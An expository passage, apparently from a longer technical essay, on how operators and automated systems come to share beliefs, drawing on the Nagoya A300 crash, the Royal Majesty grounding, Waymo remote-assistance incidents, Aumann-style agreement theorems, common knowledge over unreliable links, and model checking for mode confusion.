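| 0 | Go-around mode begins at about 1,070 feet, and thrust increases |
| 13 | Someone in the cockpit engages both autopilots, with go-around mode still active |
| 31 | The autopilots have moved the stabiliser almost to its nose-up limit |
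| 57 | The captain says that he is taking over, at about 510 feet |
| 66 | The captain calls out "Go lever", thrust increases again and the aircraft climbs steeply |
| 86 | The aircraft reaches about 1,730 feet, and its nose drops |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The pilots and the autopilots were controlling different parts of the tail. Pushing the control wheel forward moves the elevators, hinged surfaces that tip the nose down. The elevators are attached to the stabiliser, a larger surface that also tilts and sets the aircraft's balance. The first officer kept pushing the wheel forward to get back down to the landing path. The autopilots, in go-around mode, tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose up, and tilted it further to compensate when he pushed harder.

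The pilots meant to land while the autopilots were flying a climb, so this was a mismatch of intent and not simply mode confusion. The captain noticed straight away that the first officer had triggered the lever, told him to disengage it, and then warned him twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the crew did not adequately understand how to leave the mode or what would happen if they pushed against it. The commission thought they might have engaged the autopilots hoping for help with the descent.

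The captain probably either did not realise that the autopilots were on or thought he could keep overriding them. The commission suggested that he might have carried the second belief over from flying the Boeing 747. In most of the A300's modes, pushing the wheel with more than 15 kilograms-force disconnected the autopilot. In go-around mode and the last phase of an automatic landing, no amount of force did so, and the same push could set the autopilot working against the pilot. Engineers can check a design for this kind of inconsistency between modes before it enters service.

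The aircraft's manual described overriding the autopilot as a protection against abnormal behavior, but also warned pilots not to override an autopilot that was working normally. It gave a pilot who suspected a malfunction no criterion for choosing between the two. It also did not explain that if a pilot selected a new vertical mode but left the lateral mode unchanged, "GO AROUND" disappeared from the display although part of the go-around function remained active. The commission did not say that this happened on flight 140, but the display could have misled even a pilot who watched it carefully.

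### What was already on the aircraft's channels

The crew had some information about what the autopilots were doing. The control wheel resisted strongly. Two wheels beside the central pedestal turned as the stabiliser moved, and an indicator there showed its position. But the two wheels and the indicator were not always in the pilots' field of view, and the cockpit was dark. The first officer, who could feel the resistance, did not tell the captain about it or say that he was unable to change the mode. The captain did not check whether the first officer had carried out his instructions.

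Airbus had originally designed a sound to play whenever the stabiliser was moving. Britain's aviation regulator asked the company to reduce excessive use of the sound during automatic landings, and Airbus responded by removing it from all flight under autopilot. The commission thought a continuous sound would have led the crew to notice the change or suspect a fault. Restoring the sound would have been a sensible repair, but it would have added a signal to the cockpit.

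Another repair needed no new signal, because the pilot's push on the wheel was already an input to the aircraft. In June 1993, ten months before the crash, Airbus issued a modification that disconnected the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot pushed or pulled the wheel with more than 15 kilograms-force above 400 feet. The flight computers would then treat a strong push as evidence that the pilot wanted something else. The commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the abnormal stabiliser position on flight 140.

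China Airlines received the modification in July 1993. Airbus had classed it as "Recommended", not "Mandatory", and the airline decided to install it when the flight computers next needed repair. None went for repair before the accident. The commission criticised Airbus for being slow to produce the modification and not clearly explaining the reasons for it. Pilots and autopilots had already worked against each other in three serious incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, and left the stabiliser badly out of position.

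The vehicle at the bridge could get into a similar contest. The operator might keep commanding it to take the bridge while its software treated every command as a temporary disturbance and steered back towards the detour. The repeated commands would be good evidence that the operator wanted the vehicle to take the bridge, but the software would use that evidence only if an engineer had written it to do so.

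### Surprise and delayed takeover

Automation surprise occurs when a machine does something its operator did not expect. It is often the operator's first clear sign of a mismatch, though by then there may be little time to act. Five minutes before the Royal Majesty grounded, the ship suddenly veered left and then sharply right. The second officer was alarmed and did not know why the ship had turned. He switched to manual steering, and the master ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar and saw that Nantucket was less than 10 miles away. The master ordered a hard right turn, but the ship hit the shoal before the helmsman could respond.

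Taking the controls does not give an operator the knowledge needed to use them. The second officer could steer the ship as soon as he switched off the autopilot, but he still didn't know where the ship was. At Nagoya, the autopilots had disconnected before the captain took over, but the stabiliser remained where they had put it. With 43 seconds left before the crash, he had to fly an aircraft that was badly out of trim, and he was apparently still trying to land.

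About five seconds before the captain took over, a protective system had increased the thrust. It does this automatically when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, to prevent a stall, the sudden loss of lift that follows if the angle grows too large. With the stabiliser near its nose-up limit, the extra thrust pitched the nose up further. The captain reduced the thrust for a moment, then probably decided to abandon the landing and increased it again. His intent now matched the mode that the first officer had triggered a minute earlier, but the aircraft climbed too steeply, lost speed and stalled. The captain had only intermittently used the switch that could have corrected the stabiliser, so the commission thought that even then he did not recognise what was wrong with it.

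An operator who takes over late must work out the machine's present state and also correct whatever built up while nobody noticed. If either pilot had disconnected the autopilots a second or two after they came on, the stabiliser would hardly have moved, but after 18 seconds it was close to its limit. Early detection is therefore valuable even when the operator would eventually notice the mismatch unaided.

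Part of the delay may come from the work of monitoring itself. The NTSB argued that a ship's officer used to collect information in order to steer, and so kept track of the ship's position. It said an officer who only watches an autopilot is "out of the control loop" and has much less reason to seek that information. The board cited experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) on complacency caused by automation, and by Kessel and Wickens (1982) on how well people detect failures when monitoring a system or controlling it. It concluded from this research that people are poor monitors of automated systems, but gave no effect sizes, so its report does not show how much sooner an officer steering by hand would have noticed the drift.

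STN Atlas warned in its autopilot instructions that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and suggested automating the supervision as the next stage of development. An automatic supervisor would have helped on the Royal Majesty only if it had used an independent source of position. The position alarm was already a kind of automatic supervisor, and it failed because it shared its inputs with the receiver.

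Moens and colleagues found evidence that shared awareness scores predict team performance, but this correlation doesn't show that agreement improves performance. Team members who understand the situation accurately will tend to agree, because there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. But people can also agree on something false, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did with each other and their autopilot for a day and a half.

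### San Francisco: too many questions at once

A driverless taxi that asks a remote agent for help needs a correct answer in time. During San Francisco's December 2025 power cut, some answers came late.

According to Waymo, the outage affected nearly a third of the city. The company had introduced its confirmation checks at dark traffic signals as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked well in smaller outages. This time agents could not keep up with the requests, and Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its vehicles to park and returned them to their depots in waves. Its account does not include the number of requests or the length of the delays.

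The SFCTA reported that at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. These vehicles may have stopped for reasons other than waiting for an answer.

It is unclear whether anyone in this case held a false belief. The vehicles' software already treated a dark signal as a four-way stop, and an agent would presumably have confirmed this in most cases. The requests for confirmation were a precaution against a mismatch that usually didn't exist, and they became harmful because one event prompted so many of them. Such a procedure can fail when all the vehicles need help for the same reason, even if it works when they need help independently.

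A request about one dark signal might mean only a broken lamp, but requests from many vehicles across a district are strong evidence of a power cut. The agents could have inferred this from the messages they were already receiving, but each vehicle had only its own view of the street. Without new messages, only a rule loaded in advance could have prevented the backlog, for example a rule to stop asking for confirmation after crossing several dark signals in a row. Such a rule has its own risk, because the vehicle might need help at the next junction.

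### Austin: a wrong answer to the right question

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, a driverless Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed before an agent in Michigan replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

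The vehicle had acted correctly before anyone advised it, but its human assistant's answer led it to act wrongly. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Its preliminary findings do not establish what the assistant could see, or whether the assistant answered "No" because of carelessness, a poor view or a misreading of the question.

The question was certainly open to misreading because it combined two claims, that the vehicle ahead is a school bus and that its signals are active. A "No" could mean that either is false. If the software has already identified a school bus, it would be better to ask only about the lights and stop arms. That question would fit in the same message and take no longer to answer.

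The vehicle's software could also have treated the answer as evidence rather than as an instruction. Suppose, for illustration, that the software gave a probability of 0.9 to the bus having active signals, and that agents answer such questions wrongly one time in twenty. The probability that the signals are active and the agent wrongly says "No" is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The probability that they are inactive and the agent correctly says "No" is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is therefore 0.045 ÷ 0.140, or about 0.32. That is much lower than 0.9, but still too high to justify driving past a school bus when children may be about to cross. The sensible response would be to stay stopped and look again.

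Waymo's software can reject an agent's advice, so it could make a calculation of this kind without a new channel. The calculation would require a reasonable estimate of how often agents are wrong and a trustworthy probability from the software itself. The NTSB has not said how confident the software was. If the car's cameras had a poor view of the lights, the software may have had good reason to rely on the agent.

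Remote agents' mistakes probably don't fully explain Waymo's school bus violations. In December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles to fix a software defect. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the defect could cause vehicles to pass a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm after slowing or stopping for it. Most of the incidents that led to the new federal investigation took place after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating all the affected vehicles. Investigators are examining whether the update was adequate and what caused the violations.

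## How much communication agreement requires

Several of these failures depended on a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether the ship's receiver was still using satellites or whether the school bus had its signals on. One bit can convey such a fact. Agreeing on a probability can take far more communication when each party has evidence the other has not seen. Over an unreliable link, no number of messages can make a fact common knowledge, meaning that both parties know it, know that the other knows it, and so on indefinitely.

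### What the receiver already knows

A sender only has to remove the uncertainty that the receiver still has. Information theorists measure this uncertainty as entropy, the average surprise on learning the truth. For the operator at the bridge, the average of the two surprises calculated earlier is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32, or about 0.72 bits. Someone who thought both possibilities equally likely would have 1 bit of uncertainty.

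The operator lacks less than a full bit of information about the bridge because the morning's map already provides some. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one thing for someone who knows another, here about the bridge for someone who has seen the map. David Slepian and Jack Wolf proved in 1973 that a sender can shorten its messages to the conditional entropy without seeing the receiver's information, if it knows how the two sides' information is statistically related and encodes long sequences together. Under those conditions, the vehicle can leave out what the operator already knows without seeing the map.

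A vehicle can correct an operator's map without sending its full record. Suppose the vehicle has recorded which of three roads are open, and the operator's map is wrong about at most one of them. There are eight possible records, which form four pairs of opposites, such as "all open" and "all closed". The vehicle identifies only the pair containing its record, which takes two bits instead of three. The operator then picks the record in that pair that differs from the map on at most one road. Only one can fit, because opposites differ on all three roads. But if the map is wrong about two roads, the operator will pick the wrong record and be mistaken about all three, and nothing will indicate the error.

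The figure of 0.72 bits is an average over many messages. A single report would have to use a whole bit, and the vehicle's existing report has room for one. For example, one of the mode field's three spare codes could mean "driving normally, bridge blocked". Three codes can't cover all five modes, so a designer would have to choose the three modes in which the news matters most. The operator would also have to learn what the codes mean before the trip.

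Experienced human partners convey more than their words literally mean. *The Convention Gap* (2026) measured how far play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with tightly limited hints, departed from what the hints' literal content would justify. The gap was large for pairs of people, and for people playing with two AIs that reasoned about intent, but near zero when AIs played each other. A vehicle that takes commands only literally may therefore miss part of what its operator means, and the operator may read a meaning into the vehicle's reports that its engineers did not intend.

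### Aumann's agreement theorem

The vehicle at the bridge doesn't know that the bridge is blocked. It only gives "blocked" a probability of 0.9, and the operator has to decide how much weight to give that figure. The best-known result on this problem comes from Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*. He proved that two people's probabilities for an event must be equal, however different their information, if the following premises hold:

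- They have a common prior, meaning that they would give every event the same probability if neither had seen any evidence.
- Each revises that prior by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
- Each knows what the other would observe in every possible state of the world, though not what the other has in fact observed.
- Their present probabilities are common knowledge: both know the two figures, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

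Common knowledge of the two figures means that there is a set of possible states, known to both the operator and the vehicle, across which each one's figure stays the same. If the operator would assign the event a probability of 0.8 after any observation possible within that set, then the event's average probability across the set is 0.8. By the same reasoning, the vehicle's figure is also the event's average probability across that set. Both averages use the same prior, so the two figures must be equal.

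The operator and the vehicle can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann shows this with an example of four equally likely states, adapted here to the bridge. Suppose the bridge is open in states 1 and 4 and blocked in states 2 and 3. The vehicle can tell only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, and the operator can tell only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, the vehicle gives "open" a probability of 1/2 and the operator gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability. However, the operator can't rule out state 3, in which the vehicle would think state 4 possible and so would not know the operator's probability. The probabilities are therefore not common knowledge, and the two can go on disagreeing.

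They will agree if they exchange figures. When the operator sends 1/3, both can rule out state 4. In state 3, the vehicle would then know that the bridge was blocked and would reply with 0. It instead replies with 1/2, so the operator also rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2. The vehicle's figure never changed, and the operator could have predicted it from the start, but receiving it after sending 1/3 still changed the operator's belief.

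*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that such exchanges always end in agreement if each party has a finite number of possible observations. For any number n, there is a case in which both parties repeat the same conflicting figures for n − 1 steps, which an observer would take for deadlock, and then agree. Almost always, though, one step takes the parties to the probability they would have reached by sharing all their evidence. An exact probability usually identifies the evidence behind it, because different observations seldom lead to exactly the same number. A link that can distinguish only a few levels of probability loses most of this advantage.

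In the bridge example, the conclusion both parties should draw from the operator's 0.8 and the vehicle's 0.1 depends on the evidence behind each figure. Suppose they started from even odds and have independent evidence. The operator's map makes "open" four times as likely as "blocked", and the traffic the vehicle has detected makes "blocked" nine times as likely as "open". The combined odds are 4 to 9, so after one exchange both should give "open" a probability of about 0.31 and choose the detour. If instead 0.8 was their common prior and the operator has no evidence of their own, both should settle on 0.1, because the vehicle's figure already takes the prior into account. Aumann makes a similar point with coins of unknown bias. Someone who has seen one toss land heads and someone who has seen three heads and a tail will both give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads.

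The two parties can also agree too early. Suppose the bridge is open only when the lights at its two ends show the same color. Each color is equally likely, and each party can see one light. Both give "open" a probability of 0.5, so they agree at once and have no reason to keep talking, even though together they have all the information they need.

### How many messages agreement takes

Economists had shown that the exchange ends, but not how soon. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* proved a limit on its length. If the parties take turns announcing their current probabilities, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages, where ε is the largest difference in probability they will tolerate and δ is the chance they accept of missing that target. The limit doesn't depend on how much either of them knows.

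The proof tracks the average square of the parties' estimates over all the states they might be in. This average grows as evidence moves estimates away from the middle. For example, an estimate that is always 0.5 has an average square of 0.25, while one that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time has an average square of 0.5. As long as the parties differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

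If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 messages. On the example link, if commands and reports leave at the same moment and each reply waits for the next ten-second slot, sending that many messages takes 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, but the trip takes 20 minutes at most.

Those messages contain exact probabilities, for which the link has no field. Aaronson also analyses a version in which the only messages are "high", "medium" and "low". The sender chooses one by comparing its estimate with that of an imaginary listener who shares the prior and hears every message but has no evidence of its own. The vehicle's three spare mode codes could carry these messages, but any report that used one would have to leave out the vehicle's mode. The number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²), but the proven limit is 3,072 times as high, which comes to almost a year on the example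 link. Aaronson did not try to reduce that constant, so it is a poor guide to how long a real exchange would take.

These limits have to cover every possible relationship between the two parties' evidence, including awkward ones. In one case that Aaronson constructs, each party holds a long string of plus and minus signs, and the effect of each sign depends on a neighboring sign in the other's string. Every announcement settles one disagreement and creates another, so the ordinary exchange needs almost 1/ε² messages. But a different method needs only two messages. Each party sends several signs at once, adding more random error to the later ones so that no single sign leaves a large disagreement. Aaronson proved only that every method needs at least on the order of log(1/ε) bits, which is about 3.3 bits in each direction when ε is 0.1 and constants are ignored.

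The bridge example has little of this structure. One party has a map, the other has detected a line of traffic, and a single code can convey what the traffic suggests. Agreement would take more communication if the meaning of each party's evidence depended on what the other knew. For example, stationary traffic is weaker evidence to an operator who knows that a football match has just ended, but the match matters less if the vehicle can tell that the cars are queuing in the other direction. In such cases, sending the deciding fact is usually better than continuing to exchange probabilities.

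Aaronson's limit concerns agreement, not accuracy. Two parties who ignored all their evidence and answered 1/2 would agree without sending anything. According to *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), agreement does bring accuracy if, roughly, each party's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the other's. Two reports about the same traffic jam meet this condition, but the two colored lights do not, because each light is useless without the other. When the condition holds, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a version of Aaronson's exchange with short messages brings both parties within ε of the answer they would get by pooling their evidence, using on the order of 1/ε³ bits.

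*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) is less favorable than earlier work to seeking agreement for its own sake. It studies parties who tell each other which action they expect to be best, and proves that reaching agreement this way can take arbitrarily many bits, even in problems that a short, well-designed conversation would solve.

### Testing the premises

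Critics have questioned the common prior more than any other premise. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. But he noted that they may also suspect each other of systematic errors. A vehicle's prior comes from its training data and its engineers' settings, and an operator's comes from experience, so there is no particular reason for them to match.

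A difference in priors can persist however much evidence the operator and vehicle exchange. Suppose the operator starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the bridge is open, because it has hardly ever closed. The map raises the odds to 36 to 1, and the vehicle's traffic evidence lowers them to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. The vehicle starts from even odds and, with the same two pieces of evidence, reaches a probability of 0.31. They still prefer different routes and have no evidence left to exchange, so they would do better to discuss how often the bridge closes.

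*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out that Aumann's proof uses assumptions the theorem doesn't list. Two people must share a prior and update it correctly, and it must also be common knowledge between them which prior they share and that each updates correctly. An operator who has never heard how the vehicle's software forms its estimates can't meet the common-knowledge requirement, even if the software is faultless.

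A machine is honest if its reports mean what the operator takes them to mean. By this standard, the Royal Majesty's receiver was not honest when it labelled dead-reckoned positions as GPS, though nobody intended to deceive the crew. Operators' commands are also an unreliable guide to what they believe. An operator might order the vehicle across the bridge because the customer is in a hurry, and software that treated the order as evidence about the bridge would reach the wrong conclusion.

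People seldom reason in a fully Bayesian way, as the officers who counted one faulty position several times showed. Aaronson points out that, under the theory, someone who has just announced a probability should expect the other party's next figure to equal it on average. With the evidence described earlier, a vehicle that sends 0.1 should think there is a 26 per cent chance that the operator's map shows the bridge as open. The reply will be 0.31 if it does and about 0.03 if it doesn't, and the average weighted by those chances is 0.1. Real operators probably move only part of the way towards these figures. If a system already exchanges probabilities, engineers can compare the vehicle's figures with the operators' replies in its logs. Replies that average well above the vehicle's figures over many trips would mean that at least one of the theory's premises has failed.

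### Calibration in place of rationality

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces full rationality with a condition that engineers can check from records. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 0.3 happen 30 per cent of the time. The paper's condition, conversation calibration, is slightly stronger because it requires forecasts to stay calibrated when grouped by what the other party has just said. For example, on all the trips where the operator sent 0.8 and the vehicle answered 0.3, the bridge should have been open 30 per cent of the time. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets this condition automatically, but a forecaster can also meet it without a prior.

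If both parties are calibrated in this sense over a long enough series of days, then on all but a fraction δ of the days their figures come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This matches Aaronson's limit with much weaker assumptions. Their final figures also have a lower average squared error than either party's initial ones. Collina and colleagues give an efficient procedure that can convert any predictive model into one that meets the condition. No procedure can do the same for the human, so the guarantee depends on how well calibrated the operator is.

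The parties can also exchange only the actions they recommend, which suits a link that carries commands but not probabilities. They count as agreeing when each expects to lose no more than ε by taking the other's recommendation, with the best outcome scored as 1 and the worst as 0. The limit then falls to 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 when ε and δ are both 0.1, which would take about 17 minutes on the example link. In the bridge example, travel times range from 4 to 20 minutes, so an ε of 0.1 corresponds to 1.6 minutes. The operator and vehicle exceed this margin because they expect to lose 2.8 and 8.4 minutes by taking each other's recommendation. Two parties with beliefs of 0.60 and 0.65 would be well within it and would not need to communicate.

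With two routes, the parties need to keep records for only four combinations of recommendations. However, the method assumes that both parties learn the true outcome at the end of each day, and a vehicle that takes the detour does not find out whether the bridge was open. Its records would mainly cover trips on which it and the operator had agreed to take the bridge, and errors that led to needless detours could go uncorrected for a long time. An operator could fill in the gaps afterwards from the road authority's closure records, without using the link.

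Even when conversations improve judgments on average, some can turn a correct judgment into a wrong one. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) separately requires that a conversation with an AI not spoil a judgment the person would have got right alone, and that it help where the person would probably have erred. In Austin the roles were reversed, and a person's answer spoiled a machine's correct decision. Designers of remote assistance may therefore need to keep both the person and the machine from spoiling each other's correct judgments.

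### Agreement without a common prior

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption of a common prior and studies how much communication several people and AI systems need to agree on several objectives. With M objectives, N parties and D possible states per objective, any method needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits in some cases. One procedure always succeeds within on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.

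The term containing D arises because the parties start from different priors. In the first stage of the procedure, they exchange estimates until their beliefs are consistent with some common prior. Each surprising message allows at least one party to rule out some states, and with D states this can happen only a limited number of times. From then on, they proceed much as Aaronson's parties do. For one operator, one vehicle and one question, the total communication is of order D + 1/(ε²δ²). D is 8 if the states cover only whether the bridge is open, what the map shows and whether there is traffic, but it would be enormous if they described a street in full.

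These figures assume unlimited computing power. Nayebi also considers parties who can only estimate probabilities by sampling, and who must be hard to distinguish from perfect Bayesians. Even for two such parties with a common prior and very loose targets (ε and δ both 1/2), the upper bound on the number of calculations has about 19 trillion digits. The bound applies to one procedure, so agreement may take less computation. Still, it shows that a short conversation can require an impractical amount of computation, which is a good reason to prefer calibration methods on real machines.

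Nayebi concludes that people should choose a small set of objectives for AI systems instead of encoding all human values. In the discussion of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, an online summary of the work, one participant objected that some bits are much easier to supply than others, since a large language model's training text already contains about 10¹⁵ of them. This difference matters in practice, although it doesn't affect the proof, which counts bits however they are supplied. A vehicle can easily load gigabytes of maps and rules at the depot, then have only a few spare codes per report on the road.

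### Common knowledge over an unreliable link

Aumann's theorem requires common knowledge, which a group can lack even when everyone in it knows the fact in question. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, illustrate this with a puzzle in which children can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. Suppose two of them are muddy. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which they can all see already, and asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both muddy children answer no. Each then reasons that the other would have answered yes on seeing only clean foreheads, so when their father asks again, both answer yes. They could never have worked this out without the announcement. A report can therefore be useful even if it tells the operator nothing new about the road, because it also establishes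 what the operator and the machine know about each other.

Halpern and Moses then consider two generals on opposite hills who will win if they attack together, but either would lose alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn" but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends an acknowledgement. B can't attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, so A must acknowledge that, and so on.

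No number of acknowledgements is enough. Suppose a plan worked with a certain number of delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it did not. The plan would therefore work without that message. Repeating the argument removes every message, but then General B would never hear of the attack. The generals can therefore be certain of never attacking separately only if they never attack at all.

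Halpern and Moses prove that if messages may fail to arrive, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. Guaranteed delivery doesn't solve the problem if the timing is uncertain. Suppose every message arrives either at once or exactly one second later, with no record of when it left. The sender must wait a second to be sure that the receiver has it, and each further level of "I know that you know that I know" takes another second. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the sender and receiver never reach it.

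In practice, states weaker than common knowledge are often enough. If both sides have the same clock and every message arrives within a known delay, a message that includes its sending time becomes common knowledge once that delay has passed. If the clocks differ slightly, the parties can have what Halpern and Moses call timestamped common knowledge, in which each knows the fact when its own clock reaches an agreed reading. The ten-second cycle on the example link could serve as such a clock, with both sides changing plans at the start of a numbered cycle. Other tasks only require everyone to learn a fact within a few seconds of each other, or to learn it eventually.

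These weaker guarantees also depend on delivery. If messages can be lost, the generals can't even guarantee that when one attacks, the other will eventually follow, though they can make it very likely. Suppose the operator must send a mechanic to whichever route the vehicle takes, and the link loses one report in ten. If the vehicle includes its change of route in three successive reports before turning off, the chance that all three are lost is one in a thousand. This assumes the losses are independent, but a hill that blocked one report would probably block the next two as well.

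Taken strictly, the result means that an operator and a vehicle on an unreliable link can never meet the last premise of Aumann's theorem by exchanging their probabilities. Halpern and Moses explain why people and computers can still coordinate: it can be reasonable to act as if a fact were common knowledge when neither party will ever observe anything that could contradict that assumption. They also point out that a group can have common knowledge without sending messages, as when licensed drivers all know what a red light means and know that the others know it too. Engineers can likewise give a vehicle and its operator common knowledge of the rules by programming them into the vehicle and teaching them to the operator before the vehicle leaves.

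## Agreement reached before the task begins

Training and programming give an operator and a vehicle the same rules only if the manual and the software describe the same machine. Engineers can check this before the vehicle leaves. The two sides can also agree beforehand on a plan, a few conventions and a procedure to follow if they lose contact.

### Comparing the manual with the machine

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a systematic way to make the comparison. An engineer draws one diagram of the machine's modes and the events that change them, and another of the modes and changes that the manual describes. The engineer also decides which differences matter for the task. A program then applies every possible event to both diagrams together and records each pair of modes it reaches. If a pair differs in a way that matters, the design allows mode confusion, and the events leading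 to that pair show how it could happen.

Suppose the manual for the vehicle at the bridge gives two rules: "stop" makes the vehicle hold its position, and "go" makes it follow the operator's route again. The software has a further rule that the manual omits. After 60 seconds on hold, the vehicle enters a late-hold mode, from which "go" lets it choose its own route. The search finds this sequence:

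| Event | Vehicle's mode | Mode the operator expects |
|---|---|---|
| Start of trip | Follow | Follow |
| Operator sends "stop" | Hold | Hold |
| 60 seconds pass | Late hold | Hold |
| Operator sends "go" | Choose | Follow |

At each step the program also tries the other events, such as sending "go" before the minute is up. These lead only to pairs it has already recorded, so it stops after four pairs. The difference between hold and late hold is harmless in itself, because the vehicle is stationary in both. The difference between choose and follow is harmful, because the operator expects the vehicle to cross the bridge, but the vehicle gives "open" a probability of only 0.1 and takes the detour.

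If the vehicle reports both hold modes with the same code, an operator who reads every report still can't tell what "go" will do. Adding the 60-second rule to the manual would help only operators who time each stop. Engineers could instead give late hold one of the three spare mode codes, or change the software so that "go" always has the same effect. They should then repeat the search, because a repair can create a new mismatch.

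### A surprise in the MD-88 autopilot

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) examined an automation surprise in the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. Model checking is an automatic search through every state a model can reach. The surprise was already known from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators.

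In one of those missions, a crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which switched on altitude capture, the function that makes the aircraft level off. Soon after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began levelling off and, as its designers intended, switched capture off. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off manoeuvre, and with capture off, the aircraft kept climbing. The only warning was a small display window going blank. The captain noticed the problem as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, and it levelled off at about 5,500.

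Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables, whether capture is on and which of four modes controls the climb. In the pilot's simpler mental model, once the pilot switches capture on, it stays on until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot switches it off. The search took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that breaks this expectation, in which the pilot switches capture on, the aircraft approaches the altitude, and the pilot then selects a rate of climb.

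Leveson and Palmer had already found the problem by examining a specification by hand, and had suggested keeping capture on until the aircraft reached its target altitude. When Rushby made that change in the model, the original surprise disappeared, but a pilot who pressed the altitude-hold button during the climb would now switch capture off without expecting to. Rushby changed the altitude-hold button so that it only suspended capture. The next search found that pressing the capture button a second time, after levelling-off had begun, would switch capture off, but the aircraft would level off anyway. The original design had a version of this flaw too. Rushby made the capture button do nothing at that stage, and the search then covered all seven reachable states without finding a mismatch.

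The hand examination had not reported the problem with the hold button, even though the system was tiny, which is a good argument for automating the search. The result is weaker evidence about aircraft, because Rushby did not check the model against the real autopilot or try the repaired design on pilots. Leveson and Palmer warned that their fix might conflict with other goals, for example by making the autopilot switch rapidly between modes. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, describe the proofs in this field as proofs about a suitably scaled model, so a feature the engineer leaves out goes unchecked.

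The method also needs a finite set of modes and rules. A driverless vehicle's mode logic can provide one, but software that has learned from examples to recognise a closed barrier doesn't. A model check could show that the operator and vehicle agree on what happens after the vehicle detects a barrier, without showing when it will detect one.

### Forgetful operators and updated machines

Real operators don't remember the manual perfectly. Rushby modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief about capture flip at any moment, and the search found many errors. He then added a light that showed whether capture was on and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot's belief was then correct after each of the pilot's own actions, when it matters most. In the original design, a glance at the display would probably not have helped the captain in the simulator, because capture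 had gone off only a tenth of a second before he acted. In the repaired design, capture stays on during the manoeuvre, so a slightly old reading would still be right.

Javaux and Polson suggested that people unconsciously simplify their mental models by dropping the parts they rarely use. An operator who learned the 60-second rule in training but seldom leaves a vehicle on hold for a whole minute may revert to the two-rule version. Rushby proposes simplifying the taught model in this way and checking the result against the machine. A design that passes only if the operator remembers the full manual is likely to cause trouble after a few months in which the rarely used rules don't come up.

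Software updates cause the opposite problem, since the operator correctly remembers how the machine used to work. Rushby suggests checking a pilot's mental model of one aircraft, such as the Airbus A320, against the behavior of another, such as the A340, to find what pilots need to learn when they switch. Engineers could do the same with the old and new versions of a vehicle's software. They would find the sequences in which an operator's habits no longer work, and could teach operators those sequences before releasing the update.

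### Shared plans and conventions

A correct manual covers what a vehicle can do, but an operator also needs to know what it will do on a particular trip. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argue in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* that people who work together must be able to predict and redirect each other, and that both abilities depend on common ground. By this they mean the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that bear on the task. They build on the psychologist Herbert Clark, whose chapter *Common ground* argues that people can base joint action only on the information they think they share.

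Common ground lets short messages carry a lot of meaning. In a relay race, the incoming runner needs only one word to tell the next runner to reach back for the baton, because the two have practised the handover. Preparation can even remove the need for a message. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a game devised by Thomas Schelling in which two people each name heads or tails and win a prize if their answers match. Random guesses would match half the time, but players who had agreed on heads beforehand would win every time without exchanging a message.

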